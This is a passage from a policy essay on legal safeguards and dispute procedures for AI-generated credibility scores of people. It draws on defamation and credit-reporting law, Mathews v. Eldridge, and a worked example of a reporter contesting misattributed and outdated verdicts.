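The Supreme Court has allowed more regulation of reports that circulate privately. Dun & Bradstreet, whose Austrian business later refused to explain CK's score, told five subscribers in 1976 that Greenmoss, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A former Greenmoss employee had filed, and a 17-year-old whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to review court records had attributed the filing to Greenmoss. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

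The Court upheld the award in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), by five votes to four, although Greenmoss hadn't proved actual malice. The lead opinion emphasised that the report concerned no public issue and that the five subscribers had agreed to keep it confidential. In 2001 a federal appeals court drew on *Greenmoss* when it let the FTC stop TransUnion from selling marketing lists compiled from credit files.

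A track-record score doesn't fall clearly on either side of the line between private and public concern. If an employer buys a confidential report that mixes up two Ruth Millers, the mistake is much like the one about Greenmoss. But the report also contains verdicts on rent control and building figures, which are matters of public concern. A court could treat the sale as private because of its audience or as public because of its subject. The scorer would have a respectable argument for treating it as public, since *Greenmoss* considered the content of the report as well as who received it.

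### The case against mandatory contest rights

Somebody has to enforce a compulsory right to contest. If a government agency does, an official decides whether the scorer was right to call a politician's statement false. The government that appoints the official often includes the people with the most scored statements, the largest staffs and the most to gain from a reversal. Even if the agency were honest, these politicians could use it to burden their critics. A minister with 90 "false" verdicts could file 90 complaints. A small scorer that wanted to avoid such complaints would stop rating ministers but keep rating freelancers.

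NewsGuard's recent experience makes the danger hard to dismiss. It already contacts publishers before it marks them down, yet the FTC sent it a broad demand for documents in May 2025, as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally boycotted some news outlets. The FTC then approved the advertising group Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic on conditions that limited how Omnicom could steer clients' advertising. After Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard had rated poorly, asked for stronger terms, the FTC widened the conditions to cover outside ratings of journalistic standards. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions.

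The FTC has presented its inquiry as ordinary competition enforcement, and an agreement among rivals to boycott a publisher can be illegal. But in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media, after finding that it was probably retaliation. The FTC appealed. If officials can put this much pressure on critics with competition law, which doesn't regulate truth, they would be far more tempted to pressure them with a law that let officials review verdicts directly.

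This is a strong argument against letting the state review what a scorer publishes. It is a much weaker argument against ordinary defamation cases, where the scored person has to prove her claim and the judge doesn't work for her.

### Attaching duties to decisions

Congress could avoid most of this danger by regulating the use of scores, as it already does in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A public site could then call a senator's claims false without having to provide a dispute form, meet a deadline or reply to objections. The duties would begin when an employer, insurer or landlord bought the score to decide something about a particular person. A senator could hardly exploit them, because voters who read a scorecard are not deciding on an application, but Miller could use them if she applied for a staff job.

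When a government agency uses a credibility score, the First Amendment itself can support the scored person. In the 1960s and 1970s the White House, on the Secret Service's advice, refused a press pass to Robert Sherrill, a correspondent for *The Nation*, without telling him why. In *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977), a federal appeals court held that he was entitled to notice of the reasons, a chance to respond and a written final decision. An agency that refused Miller a similar pass because of her score of 70 should owe her at least as much. Requiring the agency to hear her would restrain officials rather than give them power over a critic.

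In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of data on doctors' prescriptions, partly because it singled out drug companies' marketing. A statute aimed only at ratings of political honesty would be open to the same objection. A statute covering every outside report on a person's reliability that is used in employment decisions would be closer to the credit-reporting rules that courts have long accepted. Congress could also include freelancers, whom the present wording may leave out.

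Publication and use are harder to separate in practice. A scorer could publish every score for free and sell nothing, and employers could still look people up. The Spokeo settlement suggests that a company can't market a website to recruiters and then disclaim their use of it, but a scorer that never mentions recruiters has a good defence. The duty would then have to fall on the employer, who would tell Miller that he had consulted the score and hear her response before deciding. He could easily comply, but he could also read the score, choose another applicant and give experience as his only reason, and Miller would have no way of finding out that he had used it.

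## A dispute procedure for track-record scores, worked through

A scorer that held a hearing on every verdict would publish almost nothing. American courts face a similar choice about hearings whenever the government takes something from a person. Their usual test comes from a dispute over disability benefits.

### How much process a score needs

George Eldridge's disability payments stopped after a state agency concluded that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

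- the person's interest in what the government is taking away
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguard

Under the existing procedure, the agency told people what it was inclined to decide, summarised the evidence and let them reply in writing. Anyone who lost could have a hearing afterwards and receive back pay if they won. The Court thought an earlier hearing would add little, because doctors' reports are easy to judge on paper. Justice William Brennan dissented. The wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year, and the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

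The test binds government agencies, so it would apply to a ministry that refused Miller a press pass but not to a private scorer. A private scorer still has to decide which safeguards are worth the burden, and the three factors are a sensible guide.

The Court's reasoning is less reassuring when a decision rests on a track-record score. Back pay could make up for much of a wrongly stopped benefit, but a reporter wrongly kept out of a briefing can't attend it later. A reviewer can settle from documents who wrote a post or what the building figures were. A dispute about what Miller meant by "soon" is closer to the welfare cases, in which the Court had found written submissions inadequate because the decisions often depended on whether someone was believable. A ten-minute phone call might be enough to resolve the dispute about "soon".

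A rough calculation shows when reviewing "false" verdicts is worth the money. Suppose one in four of these verdicts is wrong, and a reviewer corrects four out of five of the wrong ones. If a review takes 13 minutes, as it did for Bosse and colleagues' forecasting questions, it costs about $9 at $40 an hour. Each review removes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 wrong verdicts on average, so removing one wrong verdict costs about $43. A freelance reporter who loses one commission over a wrong verdict loses far more than that. If nobody looks up a person's score, the review may not be worth the money.

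### Matching the safeguards to the use and the person

On a public website, the right dispute procedure depends heavily on who is being scored. A senator has a press office, can answer in public, and holds power that voters need to judge. Delay would also help him, because a verdict published after an election comes too late for voters to use. The scorer should therefore publish each verdict with its evidence and hear his objections afterwards.

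A reporter needs more protection because editors hire on reputation and she may have no staff. She also quotes many people, and software can easily mistake their words for hers. The scorer should write to her before it publishes a verdict of "false", and she should be able to appeal to an outside reviewer.

For an ordinary poster with 300 followers, the best safeguard is probably not to publish a score unless she asks for one. She has made few checkable statements, so her score would be very uncertain, and the public would gain little from knowing it. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent a legislature from imposing such rules on a public site, so scorers there would have to adopt them voluntarily.

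When an employer buys a score, fame matters much less. A former senator, a reporter and someone who posts online have the same interest in getting a job they all apply for. Each should see the score and the file before the employer decides, and have time to answer.

Stewart would also match safeguards to the stakes, but would set them by sector. Full rights to test a system would apply in employment, housing and credit, limited rights would apply in content moderation, and only aggregate statistics would be available in advertising. That makes sense for the advertisements a person sees, but it works badly when an advertiser's software drops a freelancer's site because of her score. Because she loses income, the effect on the person is a better guide than the sector.

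If an agency relies on a score and couldn't repair the resulting harm later, it should give anyone affected its reasons, show her the file and hear her before it acts. The official who hears her must be free to disregard the score. A senator applying for a grant needs at least these protections, and an ordinary poster applying for a visa may also need help preparing her answer.

### The procedure in seven steps

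The table sets out a full dispute procedure for a reporter like Miller. The third column gives the law or practice that each step borrows from. The last column lists additions. Unless the table names who proposed an addition, it is an inference from the evidence on how scorers make mistakes.

| Step | What the scorer does | Where it comes from | What is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Writes to her about each negative verdict and gives its reasons | NewsGuard's practice; the tentative decision in Eldridge's case | One message for all the verdicts, and no penalty for silence |
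| 2. Access | Shows her the saved statement, the sources and the effect on her score | Credit-reporting law; the GDPR | Tests with altered inputs, which Stewart proposes |
| 3. Deadline | Finishes the recheck in 30 days, or 45 if she sends more evidence | Credit-reporting law | A "disputed" label in the meantime |
| 4. Fresh check | Has someone new review the file, and deletes what nobody can verify | The agency's recheck in Eldridge's case; credit-reporting law | A different model first, then a person who reads the file before seeing the verdict |
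| 5. Outside appeal | Sends the file to an independent reviewer | The judge's hearing in Eldridge's case; the EU's out-of-court bodies | A binding result, and power to review the scoring method |
| 6. Correction | Changes the entry, recalculates the score and keeps the error from returning | Credit-reporting law; the GDPR | A search for the same error in other people's records |
| 7. Notice to earlier users | Tells everyone who bought the old score | Credit-reporting law, if she asks; the GDPR, without a request | A dated public note for readers |

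Simple errors don't need all seven steps. Under the U.S. Code, a credit bureau that deletes a disputed entry within three business days, tells the person by telephone and confirms it in writing can skip most of the other paperwork. A scorer could likewise skip most of the steps if it quickly removes posts it attributed to the wrong person.

### Miller's dispute

Suppose the scorer writes to Miller about the 12 statements its model rejected, out of the 40 it checked. Her score is 28 out of 40, or 70 percent. She accepts ten of the verdicts and disputes two. She also complains about how the scorer chose the 40 statements.

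One of the disputed entries quotes a post about rents by the other Ruth Miller, the council candidate. Miller sends a link to the candidate's account. An employee compares the two accounts, deletes the entry and phones her the next day. The statement was never hers, so it leaves the total as well as the list of rejections:

28 / 39 = 71.8 percent

The other entry is her 2024 remark that the city had built 4,000 homes the year before. She sends the city's original release. A second model also marks the remark "false", because it finds the same 2025 revision to 3,400 that the first model found. Then a person reads the file, sees that the revision came after the podcast, and applies the scorer's published rule that a factual claim should be judged on the evidence available at the time. The verdict changes to "accurate", and this time the total stays the same:

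29 / 39 = 74.4 percent

If the scorer's published rule had been to judge claims by the latest data, Miller would have lost the dispute, and her real complaint would have been about the rule.

The two corrections add 4.4 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any score based on about 40 statements. They still matter, because each removes a false claim about her from a public page. The scorer should also search its records for anyone else whose 2024 remarks it judged against the 3,400 figure, since those people may not know they have anything to dispute.

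Miller's third complaint is that all 40 statements came from podcasts and posts on X, and none from her newspaper columns, which an editor checks. No single entry is wrong, so a procedure like the credit bureaus', which deals only with individual entries, would not help.

To settle this complaint, Miller needs to see how many statements the scorer collected from each source and the rule it used to select them. The scorer also has to say what its score is meant to describe. If it claims to rate her public statements in general, leaving out her columns is hard to defend. If it says it rates only what she says on podcasts and X, the sample may be fine, but the label on the page is wrong.

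A reviewer with power over the method could then order a new sample. Suppose columns contain 60 percent of Miller's checkable statements. The scorer draws 40 statements from them at random, and its model judges 34 accurate, or 85 percent. Weighting each source by its share gives

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 74.4 ≈ 81 percent

The score could equally have fallen, so both sides should agree on the sampling rule before anyone judges the new statements, and Miller should have to accept the result. The scorer must also apply the rule to other columnists. Otherwise it would compare Miller's edited columns with her rivals' unedited remarks.

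### What reviews cost and who should pay

Forethought estimates that evaluating one claim might take thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for. In a separate estimate for short notes on social media posts, it prices 1,000 tokens from a good model at about one to ten cents. At 5,000 tokens each, Miller's 40 statements would cost $2 to $20 to judge, which is within Forethought's range of cents to hundreds of dollars per person.

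Reviews cost more because people do them. The human checks of Miller's two entries would cost about $17, or roughly $9 each, which may exceed the cost of the whole score. AI judging has been getting cheaper, but reviewers' wages probably won't fall, so reviews will take up a growing share of a careful scorer's budget.

The total cost depends on how many people dispute. Stewart estimates that credit bureaus receive about 8 million disputes a year from 200 million people, or 4 percent, at $5 to $10 each. Both the rate and the cost per dispute may be too low for a scorer to rely on. Equifax alone received 765,000 disputes a month, or 9.2 million a year, though one person can file several. Those disputes were cheap partly because nobody read most of the documents.

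A scorer that rates 10,000 people on 40 statements each would spend $20,000 to $200,000. If 4 percent of those people dispute three verdicts each, the reviews would take 260 hours and cost about $10,400. With clear notice and an easy form, a quarter might dispute, roughly the share who found a possible error when the FTC helped people check their credit reports. The reviews would then take 1,625 hours and cost $65,000. Outside appeals and new samples would add to both totals.

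The scorer should pay, because it decided how many people to rate and which model to use, and it can recover the money from the businesses that buy its scores. If every wrong verdict costs the scorer $9 or more to fix, it has a reason to choose a better model or score fewer people, which it would not have if volunteers or taxpayers paid. Forethought thinks an expensive assessment can make sense when many readers reuse it. The same is true of a correction, because one review fixes the score for all of them.

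In *Mathews*, the Court warned that the cost of protecting people who turn out to be ineligible for benefits may reduce the money left for those who deserve them. A scorer could guard against a similar problem by setting aside review time for each person, so that a minister's 90 complaints don't use up the time available for everyone else's.

Some people will need help even if the review is free. Stewart suggests publicly funded services that test systems on behalf of people who lack the skill or money. That would suit a job applicant, but public money would be riskier for disputes over politicians' scores, since politicians control the budget.

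### Opinions, hobbyists and old copies

Miller's statement that rent control has worsened the housing shortage might be rated "false" at all seven steps, although economists disagree about it, because each reviewer would be asked whether it was true. She should therefore be able to object that it isn't a checkable fact. The reviewer would then ask the scorer what evidence would change its verdict. If nobody can name any, the scorer should drop the statement.

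Politicians will call their false statistics opinions, but asking what evidence could prove a statement wrong usually shows which ones are factual claims. "Crime doubled last year," for example, could be disproved by an obvious source. The scorer should also look for opinions among the statements it accepted. Dropping Miller's rent-control statement would raise her score to 29 out of 38, or 76.3 percent. If two of her accepted statements are also opinions, the fair score is 27 out of 36, or 75 percent.

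A hobbyist who runs a free leaderboard can't pay for outside appeals, and a rule requiring them would close the site. The basic steps are manageable, though. If the site scored 1,000 people and 4 percent of them each disputed three verdicts, the reviews would take 26 hours. If a quarter did, the reviews would take more than 160 hours, and the hobbyist should take down any verdict that nobody has time to check. At a minimum, the site should show its evidence, list an address for complaints and remove misattributed statements.

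Corrections also have to reach old copies of a score. An employer may have saved the page that showed Miller at 70 percent, and an AI model may have learned the figure in training. Under the U.S. Code, a credit-reporting agency that interviews people such as neighbours can't repeat a damaging remark from those interviews in a later report unless it checks the remark again or received it within the previous three months. A scorer could similarly sell scores that expire after three months and require buyers to get the current score before using it.

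Miller may face the same error at several companies if they all bought one faulty podcast transcript. The national credit bureaus must run an automated system through which a lender can report a correction to all of them. Scorers that share a supplier could set up a similar system. Corrections won't change screenshots of the old score, but the dated public note would help anyone who checks the original page.

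### Chatbots that rate a person on request

Most of the procedure fails if an editor skips the scorer and asks a chatbot to rate Ruth Miller's reliability from 0 to 100. The chatbot searches the web and writes a number and a paragraph. Its provider can't warn Miller because it doesn't know who will ask about her, and it has no entry to correct or list of buyers to notify. According to BankersOnline's *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a "file" under that law is the information on a person that an agency has "recorded and retained", so a provider that keeps nothing about Miller has no file on her. It may keep a log of the editor's conversation, but Miller shouldn't be able to read other people's chats.

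She can ask the question herself. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction* (2026) had 34 models rate the social attractiveness of 12 invented people, three times each. Most models gave nearly the same ratings each time and ranked the 12 in nearly the same order as one another, but they used the scale differently, so a 70 from one chatbot may not mean the same as a 70 from another. The study also used fixed profiles, whereas a chatbot asked about Miller has to find the material itself and may include some that belongs to the other Ruth Miller.

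An occasional mix-up is hard to catch by asking. If it happens in 5 percent of answers, 20 attempts would miss it 36 percent of the time, and 50 would miss it 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Miller could make 50 attempts in an afternoon, but the provider could make them in minutes and should do so when she complains.

A court can also order a provider not to repeat a claim, even when there is no file to correct. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case in which Google's summaries tied two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other firms. None of the linked sources made the connection. The publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court later issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated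 Claims* (2026). Such an order may be hard to obey, because a filter that blocks one sentence can miss a paraphrase.

Robby Starbuck, who settled with Meta over its chatbot, has also sued Google for defamation. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the suit continue. Starbuck says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, and that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He got the second allegation from the chatbot itself. The judge would not rule out, before any evidence had been gathered, that an AI could understand its own programming. Research on models' explanations of their own answers gives little reason to rely on the chatbot here, so Starbuck will need better evidence of what Google did.

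Providers could avoid some of these disputes by not giving numerical ratings of private individuals. For public figures, a chatbot could replace the number with a list of particular statements with links, which would give Miller something specific to contest.

As with scores on a free website, the duty may have to fall on the person who relies on the answer. The U.S. Code already has such a rule for consumer credit. If a lender refuses someone credit because of information about her character or reputation from a source other than a credit bureau, and she asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must tell her the nature of the information. A similar rule for hiring, extended to freelancers, would cover chatbot answers without requiring chatbot companies to keep files on anyone. The editor would save the question and the answer and send both to Miller before deciding. She could then point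 out that half the posts in the answer belong to a council candidate.
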